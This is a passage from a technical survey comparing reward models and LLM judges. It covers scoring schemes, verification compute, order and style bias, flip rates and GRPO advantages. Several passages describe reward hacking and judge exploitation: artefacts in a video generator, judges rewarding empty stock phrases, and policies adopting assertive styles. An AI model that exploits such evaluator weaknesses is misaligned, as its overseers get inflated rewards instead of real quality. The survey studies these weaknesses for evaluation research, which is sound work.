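Reasoning helps most on reasoning problems, where it adds 10.5 points for the 7B model and 7.4 for the 32B model. Elsewhere it helps little and can hurt: the 32B model loses 4.0 points on hard chat prompts, and the 7B model loses 4.8 on safety. The overall gain is therefore 0.8 points at 32B and 2.0 at 7B. On the PandaLM Test, a set of human-labelled pairs covering qualities such as clarity and formality, RRM leads by 2.1 points at 32B and 2.6 at 7B.

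DirectJudge is also a generative model, because it outputs its verdict as generated tokens. The comparison therefore shows what reasoning adds to a generative, relative judge. The paper doesn't include a scalar-head model trained on the same pairs from the same base model, so its results don't show whether a generated verdict is better than a scalar score.

*Reward Reasoning Model* instead compares RRM-32B with a 27-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward, the numeric model from the introductory table. Both models chose among the same 32 PPE answers to each question from MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Averaged over the three sets, RRM-32B picked a correct answer 77.4% of the time and Skywork-Reward 55.8%. Using five votes per comparison raised RRM-32B's average to 79.7%.

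The gap of more than 20 points is hard to attribute to one cause because the two models differ in many ways. RRM started from a model that had learned long chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, while Skywork-Reward started from Gemma-2-27B. RRM's training data also included pairs from maths questions with known answers. GPT-4o, a generative judge without RRM's training, scored 56.0% on the same test, practically the same as Skywork-Reward, so generating text alone can't explain the gap.

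The training pairs with checkable answers probably aren't the whole explanation either, since RRM-7B was trained without them and still reached 66.8% overall and 82.0% on MATH. This suggests that the base model's skill at solving problems matters, perhaps combined with the chance to work through a problem before judging. Judging an answer to a maths question is much easier for a model that can solve the question than for one that can only look for signs of good work. This would also explain why DeepSeek-GRM did poorly on PPE Correctness, since its base model, Gemma-2-27B, had no comparable training in long reasoning.

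RRM's lead shrinks on a broader test. Its developers report 80.7% for RRM-32B on PPE pairs from the three question sets above. Hu and colleagues ran the same model on all of PPE Correctness and measured 67.9%, only 1.2 points above the Bradley-Terry model of Liu, Wang and colleagues. PPE Correctness also includes other tasks, such as following precise instructions, and the two groups may have tested RRM differently.

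### How far training data moves a numeric model

Skywork-Reward did worse than guessing on those pairs, with an average of 48.6%. It would be easy to blame its numeric output. But DeepSeek-BTRM is also a numeric, absolute model built on Gemma-2-27B, and the two have very different strengths:

| Benchmark | Skywork-Reward | DeepSeek-BTRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 94.1 | 81.7 |
| PPE Preference | 56.6 | 68.3 |
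| PPE Correctness | 56.6 | 66.7 |
| RMB | 60.2 | 57.9 |

The models belong to the same family and share a base model, so the differences in their scores must come from the data and the details of training. These differences are as large as the gaps between families in the earlier table. The Skywork developers' training pairs evidently suited RewardBench but not PPE. On RewardBench, the Skywork model still beats RRM-32B with 16 votes (91.9).

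Good data can therefore let a numeric model keep up with a generative one, at least on some tests. ArmoRM, the numeric model with the learned gating layer, averages 69.2 on the four benchmarks with only 8 billion parameters, against 69.9 for the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM. Skywork-Reward dates from 2024 and was succeeded by Skywork-Reward-V2 in 2025, so the original model's scores aren't an upper limit for numeric models.

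Jin and colleagues varied only the training data of a Bradley-Terry model, keeping the architecture and loss the same. The model judges text, images, video, audio and 3D objects by a criterion that the user states in words, such as a preference for a particular style. After training on 248,000 general preference pairs, it scored 58.7% on their benchmark of 3,725 human-labelled pairs. Adding 69,000 training pairs with written criteria raised the score to 65.4%. A numeric model can evidently learn to follow stated criteria if its training data includes them, although people tend to associate this ability with generative judges.

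### Absolute against relative scoring

Studies that compare the two scoring schemes disagree, as the following table shows. Its last column lists what changed besides the scoring scheme.

| Comparison | Absolute | Relative | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-BTRM and DeepSeek-PairRM, average of four benchmarks | 68.6 | 69.0 | Little |
| J1 8B, PPE Correctness | 53.8 | 59.2 | Little |
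| J1 70B, PPE Correctness | 65.0 | 72.9 | Little |
| J1 8B, JudgeBench | 57.7 | 42.0 | Little |
| J1 70B, JudgeBench | 60.0 | 60.0 | Little |
| ReinDriveGen, pairs of vehicle images | 91 | 95 | Range of the scores |
| Omni-Reward, seven shared tasks | 74.5 | 69.7 | Output, base model, data |
| CE-RM 4B and RRM 32B, PPE Correctness | 69.7 | 67.9 | Size, base model, data, training |

J1 is a family of generative judges that Whitehouse and colleagues built in 2025. Hu and colleagues list scores for versions that choose between two answers and versions that rate one answer, matched in size and trained on the same 22,000 examples. On PPE Correctness, the versions that choose score 5.4 and 7.9 points higher at the two model sizes. On JudgeBench, another benchmark for judges, the version that rates scores 15.7 points higher at 8B, and the two versions tie at 70B. So seeing both answers doesn't reliably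 help, even within one family of models.

The cleanest test of numeric models comes from video generation. In *ReinDriveGen*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) train a model that generates driving videos, including rare events such as a car spinning on the spot or rolling over. No real footage exists for most of these scenes, so they use a reward model to assess how realistic the vehicles look.

The training pairs were produced automatically. The video generator normally receives a rough 3D rendering of the scene for every frame. When it receives one for only every second or fourth frame, the vehicles look visibly worse. Two crops of the same vehicle in the same frame, generated with different numbers of renderings, therefore form a training pair in which the crop generated with more renderings is labeled as better.

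Both reward models use the same frozen image network, which turns a crop into a vector. The absolute model converts each vector into a score between 0 and 1, and the difference between two scores predicts the winner. The relative model feeds both vectors into a small network together, in both orders, and combines the outputs:

$$P(I_1 \succ I_2) = \sigma\left(\frac{s_{12} - s_{21}}{2}\right)$$

Here $s_{12}$ is the output with crop $I_1$ first and $s_{21}$ the output with $I_2$ first. Swapping the crops reverses the sign, so the order can't change the verdict. On held-out pairs, the relative model was right 95% of the time and the absolute model 91%.

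The quality levels in this dataset form a strict order, so a single score per crop could represent every preference. The gap must therefore come from how easily each model learns, not from cyclic preferences. Some of the gap may be an unintended effect of limiting the absolute model's scores to between 0 and 1. Two scores can then differ by at most 1, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the better crop a probability of at most $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73. Unlike the relative model's loss, the absolute model's loss on a pair therefore can't fall below 0.31, however obvious the pair is, and training keeps adjusting the model for pairs it already ranks correctly.

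Zhang, Fan and colleagues then trained the video generator with each reward model for 200 steps on the same five scenarios. They report that training with the relative model produced vehicles with better shape, texture and lighting. Training with the absolute model brought limited improvement and sometimes artefacts, which they attribute to reward hacking. They support these findings with example images, but give no scores or ratings from independent viewers.

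This training comparison also changes both the reward model and the form of the reward. The relative model's reward was a win rate. The generator made 16 videos per scenario, the reward model compared every pair of matching crops, and a crop's win counted only if its predicted probability was above 0.85. Training used the absolute model's raw scores directly. Small differences in raw scores between similar videos may have misled training, as the paper argues, but the developers could have converted absolute scores into win rates too. Without that control, the better videos may be due as much to the win rates as to the relative model.

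The two results in favour of absolute scoring have more confounds. Jin and colleagues compare their Bradley-Terry model with a generative, relative model trained by reinforcement learning. The Bradley-Terry model was trained on all 317,000 pairs and the generative model on 10,000, and they started from different base models. The published overall scores are 73.7% for the Bradley-Terry model and 69.7% for the generative model, but the generative model has no results for the two audio tasks. On the seven tasks they share, the Bradley-Terry model's lead grows to 4.8 points. The generative model did better on one task, judging images made from a text description, with 71.2% against 67.1%.

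(Those figures leave out pairs that annotators called a tie. With ties included, the numeric model's lead is about the same, but the test favours it. The researchers set the score difference that counts as a tie at whatever value gave the highest accuracy, while the generative model had to declare ties by itself.)

Hu and colleagues make the strongest case for absolute scoring. Their model, CE-RM, rates one answer at a time. It has 4 billion parameters and its main training stage used about 5,700 pairs, yet it slightly beats RRM-32B on PPE Correctness. RRM-32B leads on RewardBench, by 91.2 to 89.0. But CE-RM started from a newer base model, and a much stronger model, Qwen3-Max, wrote its first training examples and helped select the rest. Hu and colleagues give no RewardBench 2 scores for relative models, so their claim that CE-RM is especially good with several candidates is based only on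 comparisons with other absolute models. One of those, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores 75.9 on RewardBench 2, compared with 74.6 for CE-RM with a single judgement.

Their more useful experiment examines a weakness of absolute generative scoring. A model that judges two answers in separate runs may apply different criteria to each. Qwen3-Max rated single answers directly, with criteria it wrote after seeing the answer, or with criteria it wrote from the prompt alone and applied to every answer.

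| Benchmark | Answers per prompt | Direct | Criteria per answer | Shared criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 90.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 4 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
| RM-Bench | 6 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |

Sharing the criteria adds 0.3 points over separate criteria with two answers, 1.0 with four and 1.5 with six. The benchmarks also differ in content, so the number of answers may not be the only cause. But a larger gain with more answers is plausible, because an absolute judge's standard is more likely to shift when it scores more answers, and shared criteria give it some of the consistency that a relative judge gets from seeing the answers together.

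Differences other than the scoring scheme explain most of the disagreement between these studies. When the scoring scheme is nearly the only difference, relative scoring usually wins, by 0.4 to about 8 points, with J1 on JudgeBench as the exception. In the other cases where absolute scoring wins, the absolute model also had more data, a newer base model or a better teacher. The tests also favour relative models, because most of them present exactly two answers, the format those models were trained on.

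### What written checks cost at a fixed budget

All these comparisons leave out the computation needed for each judgement. A generative judge that writes hundreds or thousands of tokens uses computation that could instead produce more candidate answers. For problems with a definite final answer, *self-consistency* can select an answer without a reward model. The policy solves the problem many times, and the method selects the most common final answer.

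Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared self-consistency with generative verifiers at equal compute. In their experiments, one language model both solves the problems and writes the checks. The verifiers compute rewards as GenRM-CoT does, and the solution with the highest reward wins. The cost, measured in units of one solution, is

$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

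where $S$ is the number of solutions, $V$ the number of checks per solution and $\lambda$ the length of a check relative to a solution. Their fine-tuned verifiers write checks up to twice as long as a solution, so $\lambda = 2$. With 32 checks, one verified solution costs as much as 65 unverified ones.

This changes the picture completely. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the verifier needs only a quarter as many solutions as self-consistency for the same accuracy, which looks efficient. After counting the checks, it needs eight times as much compute. The other experiments gave similar results:

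| Solver and test | Verifier | Compute to match self-consistency | Reported gain | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MATH | Fine-tuned | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama 8B, AIME 2024 | Fine-tuned | 16× | Almost double | 256× |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | Fine-tuned | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 70B, MATH | Prompted | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ 32B, AIME 2025 | Prompted | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |
| Llama 70B, GPQA | Prompted | Not given | 2.5% | 256× |

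(AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for school students, and QwQ is a reasoning model.)

In the first row, self-consistency stopped improving at about 128 solutions. Using 128 times as much compute is equivalent to generating more than 16,000 solutions, which is roughly the compute used in the largest setting tested, 256 solutions with 32 checks each. Some of the gains are also tiny. The tests used 128 problems from MATH and 64 from GPQA, so an improvement of 1.7% or 2.5% amounts to about two problems.

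Written checks were most useful on hard problems, where the right answer may be in the minority. On the hardest level of MATH, they improved accuracy by up to 30% relative to self-consistency. Fine-tuning the verifier also helped. For Llama 8B, the fine-tuned verifier needed as little as one-sixteenth of the compute that a prompted one did to reach the same accuracy.

A developer who uses written checks has to divide the compute budget $C$ between generating solutions and checking them. With too few solutions, none may be correct, and with too few checks, the verifier may miss the correct one. Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grows as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per solution as $C^{0.39}$. At ten times the budget, the best split therefore has about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many checks per solution.

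### Numeric and written verification at the same budget

Self-consistency is the only alternative tested in those experiments. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds numeric reward models to the comparison. The solver is a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The numeric verifier has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained with a Bradley-Terry loss on correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. The generative verifier, Heimdall, is built on the same model as the solver.

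Used alone, the numeric verifier was less accurate than self-consistency. With 32 solutions per problem on AIME 2025, choosing the highest-scoring solution gave 60.8% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for self-consistency. With more solutions, it is more likely that a wrong one gets a very high score by accident.

*Weighted self-consistency* fixes this by combining the two methods. It adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose a policy answers the question about 91 five times. Three solutions conclude that 91 is prime, with scores of 0.95, 0.1 and 0.1, and two conclude that it isn't, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. Self-consistency picks "prime" by three votes to two. Best-of-N also picks "prime", because of the 0.95. Only weighted self-consistency picks the correct answer, "not prime", because its scores total 1.7, against 1.15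 for "prime".

The researchers also tested *pessimistic verification*, which takes the average score of the solutions behind each answer and subtracts a penalty if there are few of them:

$$\bar{r}_a - \frac{\alpha \ln N}{1 + n_a}$$

Here $\bar{r}_a$ is the average score of the solutions that end in answer $a$, $n_a$ is the number of those solutions, $N$ is the total number of solutions, and $\alpha$, set to 0.5, controls the penalty. The table shows accuracy with 32 solutions.

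| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Self-consistency | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N with the numeric verifier | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted self-consistency | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

The combined methods beat self-consistency by 0.5 to 2.5 points and added very little computation. Generating the 32 solutions took $2.0 \times 10^{16}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs), and scoring them with the numeric verifier took $4.1 \times 10^{14}$, or 2% of that. Checking each solution once with Heimdall took $3.1 \times 10^{16}$, more than generating them. On one NVIDIA H100 processor, the numeric verifier took 1.66 seconds and Heimdall, with two checks per solution, took 57 minutes.

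At equal budgets on AIME 2025, a single written check per solution never beat the combined numeric methods, even with 128 solutions. Heimdall worked best with two checks per solution, which outperformed the numeric methods above $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs or 22.5 minutes per problem. Based on the compute figures above, that FLOP budget covers about 34 solutions with numeric scores, or eight or nine with two written checks each. At smaller budgets, numeric scoring leaves compute for more solutions, so the verifier is more likely to have a correct one to select. At larger budgets, extra solutions add little, and using the compute for better checking helps more.

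The paper's most striking result is a 15.3-point lead for the numeric methods at a budget of 13.8 minutes. According to the paper's timings, Heimdall needs about that long to handle a pool of just two solutions. At 15.7 minutes, enough for four, the lead drops to 2.8 points. AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Montgomery and colleagues calculate their margins of error by redrawing the sampled solutions, so the margins don't account for chance in which problems the exam contains.

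The difference in compute comes as much from model size as from generating text. Heimdall has about 20 times as many parameters as the numeric verifier, and compute grows roughly in proportion. A numeric verifier of Heimdall's size would use around $8 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs to score 32 solutions, about 40% of the compute used to generate them, though it would still be fast because it generates no text. The study shows that a small numeric verifier is a good use of limited compute, but not whether numeric or generative verifiers are better at the same size.

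These thresholds apply only to problems where several solutions can reach the same final answer. Poems have no final answer to match, so a developer who wants the best of 32 poems can't use self-consistency or either combined method. A numeric model would have to be used alone, and that is the setup in which it did worst on AIME.

The compute a relative judge uses also depends on the number of comparisons. The RRM developers measured the effect with eight solutions to each MATH problem. A knockout tournament takes seven comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 28. With one judgement per comparison, RRM-32B reached 90.0% accuracy with the tournament and 90.3% with Elo ratings. With eight votes per comparison, it reached 90.4% and 90.5%. If the Elo ratings used every pair, raising accuracy from 90.0% to 90.5% took 224 written judgements per problem instead of seven.

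## Tests that change the order, wording or style of the answers

A high benchmark score doesn't show why a reward model picks the right answers. A model that prefers "No, 91 is 7 times 13" to the claim that 91 is prime may have checked the multiplication, or it may favour whichever answer comes first. To tell these apart, researchers change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers or the tone of one of them, and count how many judgements change. The test needs no correct labels because it compares the model's verdicts before and after the change. It therefore measures stability, not accuracy. For example, a model that always picked the longer answer would give the same verdict when the answers were swapped, even if that answer was wrong.

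### Order bias

*Order bias* is a change of verdict caused only by which answer comes first. It can occur only in models that take several answers as input together, such as RRM, PairRM and, when it is given more than one answer, DeepSeek-GRM. Skywork-Reward can't have order bias because it scores each answer separately.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested judges in 2023 by swapping the order of the answers. The usual measure is the *flip rate*, the share of pairs for which the preferred answer changes after the swap, which would be 50% for a judge that guessed at random. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier studies with flip rates of 25% to 50%.

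Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, measured flips for three models that compare images:

| Judge | Correct, original order | Correct, reversed order | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.9% | 59.9% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.3% | 51.5% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8% | 65.8% | 25.5% |

A model can be about equally accurate in both orders and still change its verdict often, as Qwen3.5-9B does on more than half of the pairs. When a verdict flips, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the pair counts as 50% correct whatever the images show. On pairs where its verdict stays the same, Qwen3-VL-8B is right about 71% of the time, the same as the model nine times its size. Its overall accuracy is therefore lower than the larger model's because it flips more often.

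Norman and colleagues use a different measure, the judge's overall lean towards one position. Let $f$ be the share of pairs for which the judge picks the first answer in both orders, and $s$ the share for which it picks the second in both orders. If there are no ties, the lean is

$$\left|P(\text{first wins}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| = \frac{|f - s|}{2}$$

The flip rate is $f + s$, so it must be at least twice the lean. Among 21 judges tested in March and April 2026, the lean ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, so Qwen must have flipped on at least 38% of pairs. A judge with a lean of 0.002 could still flip often, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Newer models didn't always have smaller leans. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lean of 0.004, but GPT-5.4 had one of 0.083. Running the same prompt again doesn't reveal the bias, since Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had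 the largest leans and both reproduced their own verdicts almost perfectly.

A judge's lean towards the first or second answer can change direction with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested judges on summaries, the same model's verdict depended on the order in 329 cases, and in 273 of them it picked whichever summary came second both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 794 of 908 such cases and picked whichever came first both times only once, although its lean in the tests by Norman and colleagues was just 0.041. A developer therefore has to measure order bias on the data the judge will evaluate.

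Written reasoning doesn't remove order bias. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models choose between a research design and a copy with a planted flaw. Often a model chose the sound design in one order and the flawed one when the order was reversed. In 92.0% of these cases for Claude Opus 4.6, the rationale it gave when it chose the sound design correctly identified the flaw.

But many flips do little harm. According to Pan and colleagues, order bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the pairs that produce most inconsistent verdicts often matter least for the final ranking. If two answers are equally good, best-of-N loses nothing by choosing either. The flips in *Tampered ML* are more worrying because one of the two designs was known to be worse.

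### What it costs to remove order bias

The simplest remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts disagree. This doubles the number of calls, so comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers takes 240 judgements instead of 120. An absolute model, which scores each answer separately, needs 16. Bai and colleagues chose absolute scoring for reinforcement learning partly for this reason.

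It may not be necessary to judge every pair in both orders. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a judge's internal activations, to predict from one order whether the verdict would flip in the other. For all four judges tested, the probe beat predictions that didn't use activations. A developer could run the second order only for pairs whose verdict is likely to flip, but this requires access to the activations, which commercial services don't usually provide.

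Shuffling the answers before each vote requires no extra calls to the judge if the developer already plans to take several votes. Suppose a judge picks answer A with probability 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Across shuffled votes, A wins 65% of the time, so a majority vote will usually choose it. But if the judge always picks the second answer, A and B each get about half of the votes. More votes don't help in that case, because shuffling removes the advantage of a position but adds no information about which answer is better.

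If a developer needs only average results, judging each prompt's answers once, in random order, may be enough. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) ranks five models' answers together. An answer's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position in the prompt, compared with the 20% expected without bias. Randomising the order for every call spreads this advantage evenly across the models, although any single ranking may still be wrong.

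Developers can also train the judge to be consistent. Pan and colleagues describe a reward given only when the judge reaches the correct verdict in both orders, an approach they attribute to J1. The extra judgements are then needed mainly during training.

### Changing the style of one answer

Order bias affects only models that read answers together, but any reward model can respond to style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scoring scheme affects this response to style, using three "distractor" features: assertiveness, prolixity (dense, elaborate language) and sycophancy (a flattering, agreeable tone).

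The judges were two Llama and two Qwen models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each judge first chose between paired answers from MT-Bench, a set of questions with answers from several language models. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the rejected answer to add one distractor, with instructions to keep all facts, figures and mistakes. A flip occurred if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

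The researchers tested every judge with both scoring schemes. For relative scoring, the judge chose A, B or a tie, and they combined its token probabilities from both answer orders, so order bias can't explain the flips. For absolute scoring, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 7, and they weighted the ratings by their probabilities. Averaged over the judges and distractors, relative verdicts flipped in about 35% of cases and absolute ones in about 9%.

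The table also shows results from a second dataset, in which both answers follow all the prompt's formatting instructions and differ only in style. The judges had to assess only formatting, so a tie is the correct result.

| Judge | Flips, absolute | Flips, relative | Correct ties, absolute | Correct ties, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
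| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

Larger judges were no more resistant than small ones. The relative prompt's instructions to ignore length and be objective evidently weren't enough either.

The same models gave both kinds of judgement, so the gap must come from the scoring procedure. This doesn't show that absolute scoring is better at recognising quality. A judgement flips only if the rewritten answer overtakes the other one, and if a judge's scores bunch together on a few values, a small change in either style or quality may leave an answer's score the same. Ties are correct in the second dataset only because the researchers made the answers equally good.

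Bai and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on pairs of images where people had a preference. When the model scored images separately without special training, it gave both images the same score on 40.9% of the pairs in one benchmark and 56.6% in another. With each tie counted as half correct, its accuracy was 54.6% and 53.5%, barely better than guessing. They also report accuracies of 66.1% and 64.5% for the same model, apparently from comparing the two images directly. The comparisons therefore detected real differences that the separate scores missed.

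Tripathi and colleagues answer this objection well, at least for large quality differences. They took answers that broke one, two or three formatting instructions and made them more assertive. Relative judges then became much less accurate at picking the answer that followed every instruction, especially when the other answer broke only one or two. Absolute judges stayed about as accurate as before. A coarse scale can't explain why their accuracy held up, because they still had to tell the two answers apart.

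The MT-Bench result is also harder to interpret than the formatting result. Readers may reasonably prefer a more confident or polite answer to an open-ended question, so some of those flips may not be mistakes. All four judges were prompted general-purpose models, so the 35% and 9% figures may not apply to trained reward models such as RRM. The experiment also didn't include numeric reward models.

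Training can reduce the ties. Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on about 48,000 annotated examples, then on about 4,000 preference pairs, while keeping its scores absolute. Its tie rates fell to 12.2% and 20.7%, and its accuracy, with ties still counted as half correct, rose to 68.4% and 63.9%. This is about as accurate as the untrained model's direct comparisons, but the training requires a lot of annotation.

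Length alone may now be a smaller problem than style. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict never exceeded about 0.01. But they measured this on ordinary answers, which can miss an effect that appears when someone deliberately rewrites an answer in elaborate language.

Generative judges have even rewarded answers with no content, such as a stock opening phrase that introduces a solution without giving one. Developers can label such answers "wrong" and add them to the training data, or filter them out before judging. Both fixes are easy to apply, but they cover only the kinds of empty answer that someone has thought of.

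### Altered inputs for numeric and generative models

*Reward Auditor*, the method of Zang and colleagues, also tests numeric models. It makes five kinds of change to the prompt: emphasis marks, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link and typing errors. It makes another five to the answers: synonyms, extra length, Markdown formatting, translation, and translation combined with Markdown.

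The method measures changes in confidence rather than counting flips. For a numeric model, confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability of the preferred answer. If a typing error in the prompt reduces this probability from 0.92 to 0.85, the drop for that pair is 0.07. For generative judges, the method calculates confidence from the probabilities of the verdict tokens "A" and "B".

The next step is to find out whether the drops across $N$ pairs could be due to chance. If $\Delta M$ stands for the drops, the test statistic is

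$$t = \frac{\text{mean}(\Delta M)}{\text{std}(\Delta M)/\sqrt{N}}$$

If the change had no systematic effect, a drop of 0.07 would be as likely as a rise of 0.07. A *paired permutation test* therefore flips the signs of the drops at random, recalculates $t$, and repeats this $B$ times. If $c$ of the random results are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$. With 999 repetitions and 9 such results, it is 0.01. The test doesn't assume that the drops follow a bell curve, and in these data they often don't. The effect size is the mean drop divided by the standard deviation.

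Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models. On chat prompts, the drops with a p-value below 0.05 were distributed as follows:

| Family | Models | Significant drops |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 21 | 92 of 210 tests (44%) |
| Generative | 3 | 10 of 30 tests (33%) |
| Policies trained with DPO | 2 | 5 of 20 tests (25%) |

These results give no good reason to think that either family is more robust. The generative models' apparent advantage may come from their size, since two of the three have at least 70 billion parameters, while most of the numeric models have 7 or 8 billion. Among models of that smaller size, the numeric ones had significant drops in 78 of 150 tests and the only generative one, Qwen3-8B, had them in 5 of 10, almost the same rate. The three numeric models with 27 billion parameters or more had none in 30 tests, while the two large generative models had 5 in 20. The generative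 models also had instructions to ignore style, formatting, language and length, which the numeric models couldn't receive.

The kind of change mattered more. Synonyms caused a significant drop for 20 of the 26 models, and translation caused one for 22. Some of these drops may be justified, because a synonym can damage an answer. For example, replacing "prime" with "first-rate" would make a correct statement about 91 meaningless. Drops were much rarer for mathematics and code than for chat and safety.

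Also, only a drop in confidence counts as a weakness in this test. When the answers were reformatted in Markdown, the confidence of one Skywork-Reward-V2 model rose by about half a standard deviation, which is a strong response to formatting but doesn't count as a weakness.

### Cycles and contradictions

Researchers can also check a judge's verdicts for contradictions without altering any answer. One such contradiction is a cycle, like the one among the three poems. A judge that gives each answer a fixed score cannot produce cycles, so this test applies only to relative judges.

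*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had LLM judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, 33% to 50% of the documents had at least one cycle, in which the judge preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. A document counts even if only one of its 56 groups of three summaries is cyclic, so these percentages make the judges look less consistent than they were. The cycles were concentrated in a few documents. In the worst document, 30.4% of the groups were cyclic, more than the 25% expected from random verdicts.

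Tripathi and colleagues found contradictions of this kind in 10.8% of cases for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 7.6% for the 70-billion-parameter version. They also tested rankings of three answers by replacing one answer and checking whether the other two changed places. The other two changed places in 10.5% of cases for the smaller model and 7.1% for the larger when the replaced answer came last in the prompt, and in 17.0% and 13.5% when it came first. A listwise judge's preference between A and B can therefore depend on which other answers are in the prompt.

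If answers A, B and C form a cycle in a knockout tournament, the one that sits out the first match always wins, so the draw decides the result. Comparing every pair would reveal the cycle but require more calls.

A judge's scores can also contradict its own comparisons. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, found this in 23.32% of pairs with Llama-3.1-70B. They counted a contradiction when the lower-scoring answer won the comparison or when only one of the two methods gave a tie. Many of these cases may just reflect how coarse a five-point scale is.

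To repair scores, they use a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, and weight each score by its probability. For comparisons, one of their methods adds the judge's probabilities from both orders. Suppose the probabilities for A, a tie and B are 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15 when A comes first, and 0.40, 0.05 and 0.55 when B comes first. The judge prefers A in the first order and B in the second, so the simple rule would give a tie. The sums are 1.20 for A, 0.10 for a tie and 0.70 for B, so A wins.

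These repairs reduced contradictions between scores and comparisons to 14.89%. Contradictions among the comparisons themselves fell from 15.22% to 4.40%. Most of these had involved ties, for example when A tied with B and B with C but A beat C. Such a pattern isn't necessarily a mistake, because small differences can add up. A method that produces fewer ties will automatically produce fewer of these contradictions, so the paper's reported gains in accuracy, though modest, are better evidence that the judgements improved. The repairs need no training, but they do need access to token probabilities, and the comparisons still take two calls.

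### Whether training finds the weakness

To find out whether these weaknesses affect training, Zang and colleagues chose five reward models that had done well in their audit and five that had done badly. They trained two policies with each, one under normal conditions and one with altered prompts and answers, and had GPT-5 compare the two. The worse a reward model had done in the audit, the worse the policy trained with alterations did against the normal one, with a rank correlation of −0.881.

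In these tests, the researchers added the altered inputs on purpose, and even guided the policy to write in the altered styles. In ordinary training, a policy has to produce an assertive tone or an empty phrase by itself before the reward model can reinforce it. How often that happens depends on what the policy already tends to write, how long training lasts, and whether the policy can control the feature. A policy can learn to sound confident, but it can't control where its answer appears in the judge's prompt, so order bias mostly adds noise to the reward if the developer shuffles the answers. A training run is needed to measure how often a policy will adopt a style, because a flip rate of 35% only measures how judges respond when the style is already present.

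## Experiments that train a model on the rewards

In a training experiment, researchers train a policy with a reward model and then test the policy. Few of these experiments change only the reward model, and the results with a relative judge also depend on how its verdicts become rewards.

### What GRPO does with the rewards

GRPO turns the reward $r_i$ of each answer in a group into an *advantage*:

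$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean and the standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. For each token of answer $i$, training then tries to increase

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability the updated policy gives the token, divided by the probability it had when the policy generated the answer. The update raises $\rho$ when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. The clipping removes any benefit from moving a probability by more than a fraction $\epsilon$ in one update, and the last term penalises distance from a reference policy. GRPO uses the group's average reward as its baseline, whereas an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the expected reward.

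Suppose four answers get rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.12, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Rewards of 0.999, 0.998, 0.997 and 0.996 give the same advantages. GRPO's advantages therefore don't reflect how widely the rewards are spread overall, and if the tiny gaps are noise, the policy learns from that noise.

### Converting verdicts into rewards

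An absolute reward model, whether numeric or generative, outputs $r_i$ directly. With a relative judge, the developer has to compute $r_i$ from the judge's verdicts, and there are several ways to do this.

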